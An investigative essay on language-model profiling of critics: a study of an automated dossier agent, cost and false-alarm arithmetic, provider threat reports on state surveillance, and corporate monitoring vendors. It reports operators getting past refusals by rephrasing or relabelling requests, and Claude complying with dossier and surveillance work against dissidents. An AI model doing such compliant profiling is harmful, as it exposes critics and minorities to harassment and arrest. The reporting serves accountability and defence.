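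The most complete test of profiling came out in December 2026. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent, built by researchers including some at ETH Zurich, that compiles a dossier on a person from their name and one or two details that distinguish them from namesakes. The agent could use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search past data leaks. About 140 people volunteered, and 89 of them read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100.

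Four in five of these volunteers found at least one fact in their dossier that they thought extremely hard to discover. The agent found home addresses and anonymous accounts. It reconstructed the timeline of one volunteer's two overlapping relationships, and another dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. Some of this information came from posts by relatives and friends, so an agent can still compile a detailed file on a critic who is careful online.

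The researchers also hired three private detectives, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The detectives spent about four hours on each case, at an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. The detectives could use paid databases and AI services but could not interview anyone or visit an address, so the comparison excluded the methods that give a good detective most of their advantage.

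### The price of a thousand accounts

Suppose Halvern wants to know who is behind 1,000 pseudonymous accounts that complain about its refrigerators. The agent's prices in the table come from the studies above. The human costs are based on the assumption that an investigator charges $72 an hour, as the detectives did, and spends four hours trying to name an account, one hour on a short profile (Du and colleagues' estimate), and 30 hours on a full dossier (the volunteers' guess).

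| Task, for 1,000 people | Agent | Investigator's hours (assumed) | Investigator's cost (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to name the account | $1,000 to $4,000 | 4,000 | $288,000 |
| Short profile from posts | $590 | 1,000 | $72,000 |
| Full dossier | $100,000 | 30,000 | $2,160,000 |

The first row matters most, since few companies would spend $288,000 to unmask people complaining about compressors, while $4,000 is within a department manager's budget. Even if an investigator needed only 30 minutes per account, instead of the hours assumed here, the bill would be $36,000. The agent's prices exclude the programmer's setup work, but Halvern would pay for that work only once.

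How many people Halvern would identify for its money is much less certain. At the rates from the Hacker News test, the agent would name about 669 people correctly and 74 wrongly, at less than $6 for each correct name. At the 3.4% that Wen and Li verified in real interviews, it would identify 34 people, at roughly $30 to $120 each. The accounts of working refrigerator technicians are probably closer to the second case. A human investigator would presumably fail to identify most of them too, and would cost far more.

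Halvern would also have to find the 74 mistakes among the 743 names. If a person needs half an hour to check each name, again at $72 an hour, the checking costs about $27,000, more than six times the cost of producing the names with the agent. A company in a hurry can save most of its budget by skipping this step, but Halvern would then complain to the employers of 74 misidentified people, who would not know the reason.

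### Errors inside the file

A dossier can name the right person and still contain errors. Almost 97% of the volunteers in the dossier study found at least one error in their own dossier. The researchers checked 20 dossiers in detail and found that about 3% of the statements were false. They could not determine whether another 2% were true. At that rate, a dossier with 400 claims would contain about 12 false ones.

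Some of the errors were harmless, such as when the agent mistook a pet cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. But it also cast doubt on another volunteer's professional achievements without good grounds. Antipov notes that such a claim is especially dangerous in a long, confident document that readers assume has been verified. Unlike the subject of a secret file, the volunteers could see the mistake and object.

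The errors are also more common in some entries than in others. On artificial profiles with known answers, Du and colleagues' system, running on GPT-5, was right about a person's sex 96% of the time and about income 79% of the time. The lower accuracy on income matters because somebody looking for leverage would want to know about money troubles.

Most of these figures concern plain facts such as a person's city, job or age, so they do not carry over to judgments about tone or politics. Language models use far more context than the older software that misread sarcasm and political stance, but sometimes only people who know the writer can tell what a sentence means. A technician's remark that "I could strangle whoever designed this valve" is violent if taken literally, and a post about "another triumph from Halvern" may be sincere or sarcastic.

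Dialect can also mislead a model about where someone lives. Staab and colleagues found that regional phrases gave away people's locations even after commercial software had removed personal details from their posts. The inference fails for people who have moved. For example, someone who grew up in Melbourne may still use the local driving term "hook turn" after moving to Ohio.

Informal writing may also cause more errors. Du and colleagues got results one or two percentage points better for academics than for celebrities, and attributed this to the academics' more formal style. The evidence is weak because the gap is small and the researchers checked the academics by hand but used a model to check the celebrities.

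When a language model is used to identify people, its confidence ratings often help separate correct names from wrong ones. In Wen and Li's tests, keeping only the names that the models had marked as high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest set-ups with web search.

However, the accuracy behind each confidence label varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high" and 97% when it rated it "very high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers were right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. The profiling system of Du and colleagues gave its top rating to 83% of its inferences, which makes the rating nearly useless for sorting good entries from bad. An executive who reads "confidence: high" in a file cannot know how reliable the entry is unless somebody has tested that model on that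 task.

### Scoring people for danger

Suppose a company scans posts by 1,000,000 people to find those who might become violent, and 100 of them are dangerous. Its model correctly classifies 95% of the dangerous people and 95% of everyone else, which is a generous assumption for a prediction of violence.

The model flags 95 of the 100 dangerous people and 5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 49,995 people. Of the 50,090 people flagged, only about one in 527 is dangerous. The base rate, the share of dangerous people in the whole group, is so low that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Accounts without a match have the same effect in the formula above.

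Even a model that correctly classified 99.9% of both dangerous and harmless people would list about 1,100 people, 1,000 of them harmless. A second, independent test that was also 95% accurate would cut the original list of 50,090 to about 2,590 people, of whom 90 would be dangerous. Running the same model again would help much less, because a model that has mistaken a joke for a threat once is likely to do so again. People would therefore have to review the list. At an assumed ten minutes per person, reviewing the original list would take more than 8,300 hours, or about a year's work for four full-time employees.

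By the same arithmetic, such a model is much better at finding critics than at finding violent people. If one in ten of a million posters has criticized the company, and the model recognizes criticism with the same 95% accuracy, it flags 95,000 critics and 45,000 other people. About two in three of those flagged are critics, whereas only one in 527 people flagged as dangerous is dangerous. A company that judges its threat monitoring by whether the flagged people look hostile will probably think it works well, because most angry customers look hostile.

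The five dangerous people whom the model misses could harm staff and bystanders, and someone could die. This is a serious reason to accept some false alarms. But the false alarms fall on the 49,995 harmless people, and the result may be no more than a forgotten line in a database, or may be a visit from the police. The company pays mainly for the reviewers' time, and it can spend less by having them take less than ten minutes on each person.

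## Who has been caught using language models against critics?

Almost everything the public knows about the use of language models against critics comes from the companies whose models were used. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams that look for abuse on their services, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases in threat reports. Most of the published cases involve governments and people working for them.

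### Tools for monitoring protest and opinion

The first case became public in February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, whose users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool, debug the tool's code and research political figures. According to the pitches, the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, called it the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind the company had found, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*.

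The developers used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, not to monitor anyone. The tool itself apparently ran on other companies' models, including a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI noticed it only because of the debugging, as Nover explained in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*. The claim about the security services comes from sales material, whose writers had a reason to invent an impressive customer. OpenAI banned the accounts under rules that prohibit "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", a phrase quoted in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

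OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two similar requests. One user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either system. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes more accounts, again probably Chinese, that sought help designing monitoring systems.

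The contractor that scored foreign news articles with Claude went further by having the model do the monitoring. According to Anthropic, the contractor told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst for the Chinese government. Claude also changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". The resulting briefings listed dissidents, labor and student activists, minority communities and foreign media as threats to stability, and some recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out.

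### Files on named people

Two of the users in OpenAI's October 2025 cases tried to find out who was behind criticism. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that attacked the Chinese government, and the other asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organizers. OpenAI does not describe this as a refusal, so the model may simply have failed to find them. These users were asking a chatbot questions, whereas Lermen and colleagues built an agent specifically to identify people, so the users' failure is weak evidence about what a more determined operator could do.

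The Chinese religious affairs desk got much more help from Claude. One operator ran four streams of work in parallel, giving the model material in several languages and getting back dossiers in Chinese. The templates had headings for a person's scandals and activities related to China, and one that a scholar of Asian churches would not need: *zhuāshǒu*, roughly "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage over someone.

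The subjects included Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles and an instructor at a college affiliated with the Falun Gong spiritual movement. The operator collected their birth dates, immigration dates and social media handles, along with floor plans of religious buildings. Some of these people may never have criticized Beijing. Anthropic found that the targets matched the priorities of the Chinese bodies that manage religious groups and try to co-opt or pressure them.

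A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had Claude compile dossiers to counter UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on human rights, after some of them criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and several prominent journalists, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. In addition, the user had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organization. Neither speech was to mention the UAE.

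Opponents of a government have built profiles too. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group. At least four of the group's media staff took part. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to Claude. The operators then used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

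The MEK wanted to persuade and recruit these people, so they were not its critics. But a list of Iranians sorted by politics and arrest history could put them in serious danger if it reached the Iranian security services.

### Choosing whom to act against

Three accounts connected with local police and state security in China used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, a police academy student, asked Claude to process a weekly stability report. Claude refused at least part of the request. After the student rephrased it, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance covered whom to stop from petitioning the authorities, whom to summon for coercive questioning and whose movements and communications to watch. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Claude chose the ten people or sorted names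 that the student had supplied.

The second account belonged to a municipal cyber police unit, which used Claude to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on sensitive incidents. One of the social media accounts the unit tracked was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", where the dissident Li Ying publishes protest footage and censored news from China.

The third user, a local state security bureau, had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this scouting the most serious part of the case. The bureau wrote up its method as a manual for other staff. In one of the three cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard was triggered.

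An Iranian security unit used Claude to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It chose them by running a social-network analysis, which maps how accounts are connected, on 155,216 tweets. Just reading those tweets, at ten seconds each, would have taken one person almost 11 weeks of full-time work. The unit belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

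This unit and another in the city of Qom entered their findings in a shared case-management system. Each person's file had fields for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labeled "action". The Qom unit used Claude to build software for collecting the data. One tool unmasked users of a messaging service, and another, a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility, harvested identities from social networks.

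Anthropic gives no error rate for any of these files. Nobody outside the unit knows how many of the 39 accounts it labeled correctly, or whether the claims about the ten citizens in the student's report were true.

### The Chinese "cyber special operations"

The most detailed account of an entire campaign comes from the ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. This user mainly wanted help polishing status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI read the reports, then searched the web for traces of the events described.

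In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The draft plan had six parts, including posting negative comments about her, sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and accusing her of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT and covered most of the original plan.

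The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it achieved little. OpenAI found its hashtag on several platforms, next to memes that OpenAI's models do not appear to have made. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

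The status reports referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. OpenAI could match some of them to real events. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and in 2023 Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on a rumor that he was dead. Another report described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had linked the site to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

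The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic on X, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also claimed to have made dozens of copies of his account. When OpenAI looked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts first. OpenAI could not establish whether the complaints had caused the restriction.

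The user also described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. OpenAI had no way to check these accounts of offline activity.

Little of this shows what a language model can do, because ChatGPT is only known to have edited the reports. The user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one report, that province alone had 300 human operators.

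One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. But audience size is a poor measure of harassment, because a fake obituary can frighten its subject even if nobody else reads it. The user reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, which is plausible given earlier interviews by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarizes those interviews, which showed that online threats from governments abroad led the people targeted to censor themselves and withdraw from activism. Still, Li's and Hui's accounts were both active at the end of November 2025.

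### What the providers could confirm

| Operation | Who was behind it, according to the provider | Refusals reported | Known effect on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peer Review" | Users probably in China | None | None, only the developers' claim that reports reached security services |
| Requests about funders and petition organizers | Users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies | None | None, as ChatGPT did not supply the names |
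| "Cyber special operations" | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | The plan against Takaichi | Harassment that matched some claims, but no proof of who caused it |
| News scoring | A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | None | None |
| Religious affairs desk | An operation aligned with the Chinese government | None | None |
| "Stability maintenance" | Chinese municipal police and state security | The weekly report, until the user rephrased the request | None |
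| Iranian units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Harvested identities, with unknown consequences |
| Files on UN rapporteurs | UAE government officials (high confidence) | None | None |
| MEK profiles | Staff of the group's media outlets | None | Contacts deceived by an impostor, and a false news story sent to more than 30 of them |

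Threat reports are most reliable about what users typed and what the model returned, because the provider has the records. It is harder to establish who the users were, because many hid their location and some of the evidence about their jobs comes from what they told the chatbot. Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor and not a state agency.

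Harm is the hardest part to confirm. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live. Its account of the UAE case is inconsistent on this point. The overview refers to testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but the case study says the company could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), three Citizen Lab researchers, raised similar doubts about Anthropic's findings in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, they noted that the evidence covers only what one company could detect over a short period and does not show that the scouting led to physical attacks. They also valued the operational detail, because earlier warnings about AI and repression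 had mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do.

Some of the detail comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Officials writing status reports want their unit to look busy and effective, and vendors want their tools to look popular. OpenAI's web searches help check these claims. If a rare hashtag appears online around the time a report mentions it, that is good evidence that the campaign existed, though not that it worked.

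The cases are also a selection. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and OpenAI calls its October 2025 cases a "limited snapshot" of individual users. Neither company gives a total that could be used to estimate how common the profiling of critics is. The cases leave out anyone who used only open-weight models, and they overrepresent careless operators. The "Peer Review" developers had another model for their monitoring, and the Chinese official's colleagues ran a campaign without ChatGPT, but OpenAI learned of both because someone used ChatGPT for help with code or prose.

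Both providers report on the use of their own models, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. News coverage such as Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeats Anthropic's findings without testing them independently. The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI introduces its October cases with an argument for "democratic AI" over China's "autocratic version" and refers to its own submission on US policy. That position gives OpenAI a motive to look for and publicize Chinese abuse, so the large share of Chinese cases may partly reflect where it looked.

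There are still good reasons to believe the core of the reports. Anthropic published failures that embarrass it, such as the list of ten citizens. Outside investigators had already documented parts of some operations, including the products of the commercial surveillance vendor S2T. OpenAI and Anthropic each found Chinese operations that targeted Teacher Li, on different services and apparently from different users.

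### Companies and their own critics

The threat reports describe no ordinary company using a language model to profile its public critics. The best-supported press report of something close to this concerns OpenAI.

Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers (*To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the model the text of published articles about OpenAI's internal affairs, and it searches company documents, Slack messages and email for files or channels that contain the same information. It then shows who had access to them.

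Suppose the newsletter writer Cold Chain drew on three internal Halvern documents, which 200, 60 and 45 employees could open, and perhaps only six people could open all three. A security officer could compare the access lists by hand, but would first have to work out which documents the article used. A model can do that quickly, even if the writer paraphrased everything. Five of the six people might still be innocent, or all six if the source was repeating what a colleague had said.

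The report about OpenAI relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. The report is reasonable evidence that the tool exists, but it does not show that OpenAI has used it against critics. Some leakers object to what their employer is doing, while others want attention or money, and a search for an article's source would identify a whistleblower as readily as someone selling product plans.

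Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* that some employees of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fear the agency could use newly bought AI technology to find whistleblowers. An official had told them in a memo that the technology would protect them. There is no evidence so far that the agency has used it to find whistleblowers.

The clearest case of an employer scoring its own staff comes from Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic set up by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help run the station and to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator then had staff articles scored against set criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting,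 the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. Anthropic does not report whether anyone lost their job.

The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

The reports also describe private firms as suppliers. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a political influence platform aimed at Malaysia, and its operators used Claude to produce dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and resisted, but the operators worked out milder wording with it and continued. An ordinary company could presumably have bought a similar service to use against its own opponents.

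Much of what the states did with a model would work just as well for a company. Rating articles, filling in a dossier template, translating posts and drafting briefings require no police powers, and at the religious affairs desk one operator handled four streams of such work. A company could replace "political sensitivity" with "risk to the brand" and change little else. An operator in Kenya similarly used the same Claude workflow for political and commercial publicity, producing fake grassroots posts for politicians and advertising for shops.

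The worst consequences in the state cases, such as interrogation and arrest, depend on powers that companies lack. Halvern cannot query a police database, summon a repair technician for interrogation or threaten relatives in Xinjiang. It is also unlikely to assign 300 people to harass its critics, and a court could punish it for trying, as happened to eBay.

Companies have some advantages over foreign intelligence services. They already hold their customers' complaints, addresses and purchase histories, and many can search their employees' work email. Their requests also look much more ordinary. Investigators at Anthropic could recognize the vocabulary of Chinese state security in a prompt, but if Halvern asked a model to summarize this month's complaints and list the people who made them, the request would look like customer service.

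## When does monitoring sold as staff protection become tracking of critics?

Monitoring becomes tracking of critics when a company opens or keeps a file on someone for their opinions, without any sign that they may turn violent. This can happen through the security department, even at a company that would never order a file on a critic. To keep their staff safe, companies buy monitoring that warns of protests, threats and hostile posts. Calling the product staff protection doesn't prevent it from being used to track critics, because the client decides whom to record after the data arrives.

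### What the vendors sell

Samdesk sells alerts about events near a client's staff or buildings. It searches public sources for early signs of trouble, and its analysts check the results. Samdesk and security staff from Anthropic, one of its clients, held an online session in June 2025, according to Security Magazine's *Inside a Modern GSOC* (2025). A GSOC, or global security operations center, is the office where a company's analysts watch for trouble. Samdesk's page of the same title compares alert tools by how fast alerts arrive, how precisely they give a location, and how much noise comes with them. An alert that a march has moved from noon to eleven can meet all three criteria without naming any marchers. The page doesn't mention profiles of individuals or language models.

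Liferaft, which monitors what people post online, belongs to Securitas, the world's second-largest security company. On July 31, 2026, Liferaft published a summary of several months of monitoring under the heading "Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives". Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, found that Liferaft had analyzed thousands of social media and forum posts for themes such as "anger at AI executives" and "opposition to new data centers". Someone who speaks against a data center at a town meeting would fit the second theme. Liferaft also warned of a shift from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric, which it considered worth watching because "it tracks with how movements organize", though that is how tenants' associations organize as well as violent groups.

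The published parts of Liferaft's report describe trends and name no ordinary posters. But every post in the sample came from an account, so a client who wanted names could easily find them.

ZeroFox has gone as far as naming people. It advertises AI-driven software for stopping data leaks on social media and the dark web. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security signed a $15 million contract with the company for software licenses for the intelligence office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE) investigative arm. An ICE memo presented the technology to employees as protection against doxing, the publication of private details such as a home address. Loftus reported that neither the contract nor the memo makes clear how the service will work.

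ZeroFox's earlier, better-known work involved identifying and categorizing political activists during the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, after Freddie Gray's death at the hands of the police, and again around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Intercept reported in 2023 that ZeroFox had labeled Black Lives Matter organizers "threat actors" and that the FBI later hired the firm. Some of the Capitol work was ordinary crime-fighting, since the crowd included people who broke into the building and assaulted police officers, but the label for the organizers is harder to defend. ZeroFox did the Baltimore work with people and older software, before today's language models existed.

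RANE and Kroll sell their analysts' judgment. In March 2025 RANE emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate sales of electricity and gas, to offer a tailored assessment of "rising anti-technology sector sentiment". The proposed topics included the role of conspiracy theories in that sentiment and how technology companies could respond. Nobody has reported that the commission bought the assessment.

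In a May 2026 webinar, RANE described the people behind the backlash, including artists worried about copyright, environmentalists, labor unions, laid-off workers, and people concerned about civil liberties or mental health. One analyst added that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of moving from protest to violent extremism. RANE owns Stratfor, an intelligence firm whose emails hackers stole in 2011. The emails showed that Stratfor had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola, long before language models could have done this work.

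Kroll, the largest corporate investigations firm, advertised "risk intelligence" to data center operators in June 2026, promising coverage of topics including labor tensions, public controversy and activism. Boguslaw calls such products dossiers about critics, but that goes further than the quoted material supports. The passages from RANE and Kroll concern moods, movements and business risks, and none is a file on a named person. A client could presumably order one, since investigating people is much of the work of firms like Kroll.

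Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police departments a product called Overwatch. It runs invented personas that chat with suspects by text message and on social media to win their trust and collect possible evidence. The company presents it as a tool for fighting human trafficking and protecting schools. However, internal documents that the news site 404 Media obtained through public records requests also mention "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists. One persona is a lonely, outspoken, divorced 36-year-old woman who likes baking and activism. Another is an "external recruiter for protests".

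The people who talk to Overwatch's personas do not know that they are talking to software. A persona that recruits for protests could encourage the activity it was supposed to report on. One of Massive Blue's founders said the company was proud of its work against traffickers and would not endanger investigations by giving details. When 404 Media reported on Overwatch, no arrests were publicly known to have resulted from it. The accounts of the documents do not name a language model, but a program that holds a conversation in character almost certainly uses one.

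### The S2T pilot

Only one vendor is known to have used a language model to sort people by their politics. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic concluded that the account belonged to "S2T Unlocking Cyberspace", apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone working for it. The likely customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf, and the platform was to appear under several brand names.

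Claude guessed the locations and political leanings of the people who wrote the batches of posts mentioned earlier, and assigned each person to one of six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural. The system sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government. It then turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic, styled as official government communications. The briefings broke sentiment scores down by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives.

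The same user had Claude write posts for invented people in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Some personas supported the Iranian government and others opposed it, so the operator could have worked on both sides of an argument. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and suspects that the operator was stockpiling them for later use. Its technical notes describe a set of handles as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so some of the personas may have existed only to train the platform's own software. Anthropic did not find that anyone had used those handles in a live operation.

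The labeling is documented, but it is less certain what S2T would have done next. The evidence for later steps is an S2T sales brochure from leaked Colombian military files, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and copy the membership lists, followed by phishing and the takeover of people's devices. Claude's posts could have made such accounts more convincing, but Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that real targets had been infiltrated or hacked.

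S2T's platform is a useful comparison because it shows what a product that measures political opinion looks like, though S2T did not present it as protection for staff.

| Product | What it collects | Covers named people or accounts? | Known or intended buyers | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samdesk | Public reports of events | Not shown | Anthropic | Not shown |
| Liferaft | Social media and forum posts | Not shown in its published report | Not reported | Not shown |
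| ZeroFox | Material from social media and the dark web | Yes, in earlier work | Homeland Security ($15 million), FBI | Not shown |
| RANE and Kroll | Analysts' assessments of sentiment and activism | Not shown in the offers | Energy regulator, data center operators | Not shown |
| Overwatch | Conversations with targets | Yes | Police departments | Almost certainly |
| S2T platform | Posts, locations and political leanings | Yes | Probably Gulf customers | Yes, Claude |

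### "Anti-tech extremism"

Government agencies, like vendors, use the language of extremism for people who dislike technology companies. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have circulated memos on a new category of domestic threat, "anti-tech extremism", which Wired reported on in May 2026. According to Boguslaw's account of that report, the agencies use the category against lawful speech and assembly, whether or not the people involved have committed or plan to commit a crime. Leaked State Department documents obtained by the journalist Ken Klippenstein show Secretary of State Marco Rubio telling employees that the department was monitoring an alliance of "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements".

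The category "anti-tech" is useful because some people do attack technology companies for ideological reasons, and an agency that investigates them needs a name for the pattern. But the term also describes an opinion that millions of people share. A farmer who objects to a data center's water use and a man who firebombs an executive's house both oppose something a technology company does. An analyst who starts from the opinion and looks for violence among people who hold it includes the farmer in the search from the start.

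An official label also gives private monitoring more weight, because a security department that finds "opposition to new data centers" in a vendor's report can now file it under a federal category and has a reason to pass it on. So far, no published document shows that a vendor's report on a lawful critic ended up in an FBI file.

### Attacks and threats against AI companies

AI companies have good reason to worry about violence. On April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. An hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair (Nolan, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported from the court papers that the suspect was carrying a document that attacked AI and AI executives and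 referred to "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people, but Nolan could not say whether the shooting was connected to Altman.

On April 15 a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee who had badged in. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal saw records of the incident, and The Currency reprinted the opening of the Journal's report. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. It is hard to tell from this account whether the man was making a threat or sincerely trying to warn someone, and a guard with a few seconds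 to decide could hardly have known either.

OpenAI had faced an earlier threat in November 2025, when it told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack its staff there. It also advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. The man police named had appeared a year before in a press release from Stop AI, a group that protests outside AI companies' offices.

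That connection is the best argument for paying some attention to activist groups, but it is a poor reason to keep files on their members. Hundreds of people marched past the offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026. A security team that treated every marcher as a lead would have had hundreds of names to investigate and, because attackers are so rare, would very likely have found no attackers among them.

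### Anthropic's monitoring of its opponents

The most detailed public criticism of an AI company's monitoring is Boguslaw (2026), *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, which accuses Anthropic of building an extensive system to keep tabs on people who oppose rapid AI development. The article also accuses the company of a "pre-crime" approach, in which it tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before a crime occurs. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The article's evidence is an interview with Anthropic's security staff, a job posting, and facts from two newspapers.

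The interview was with Samdesk's chief executive and is probably the 2025 session described above, since the participants match. Keon Ellison, who managed Anthropic's security operations center, recalled an executive's trip to a large city the year before. Protesters had planned a demonstration there but moved it forward because of a permit problem. Samdesk told Anthropic about the change about an hour ahead. The security team planned a different route and brought the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

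Brian Merchant, a technology writer, mocked this as a surveillance system for finding the best exit from the public. The joke is fair, but the practice is mild. Nothing in Ellison's account involves protesters' names, and the only harm to the protesters was missing the person they had come to confront. Many politicians also leave by another exit to avoid protesters. The example would be more troubling if Anthropic had kept a list of the organizers afterward, but nobody has reported that it did.

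Anthropic's person-of-interest process focuses on individuals. "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," the company told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026, adding that this allowed it to catch escalation early. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company took to the police. This suggests that the process identifies some of the right people, but its predictive accuracy can't be judged without knowing how many of the people tracked never did anything, and that number is not public.

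Nothing has become public about Anthropic that compares with eBay's misuse of its own persons-of-interest list. But eBay's list also started with a sensible purpose, so such a purpose does little to ensure that a list won't be misused later.

Boguslaw reports that Anthropic now routinely informs police departments across the country about threats. The San Francisco Standard described one of these reports in some detail. A user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, Anthropic told San Francisco police in 2025 that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The company refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy. Police did not arrest the man, and he told the Standard that he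 had been joking.

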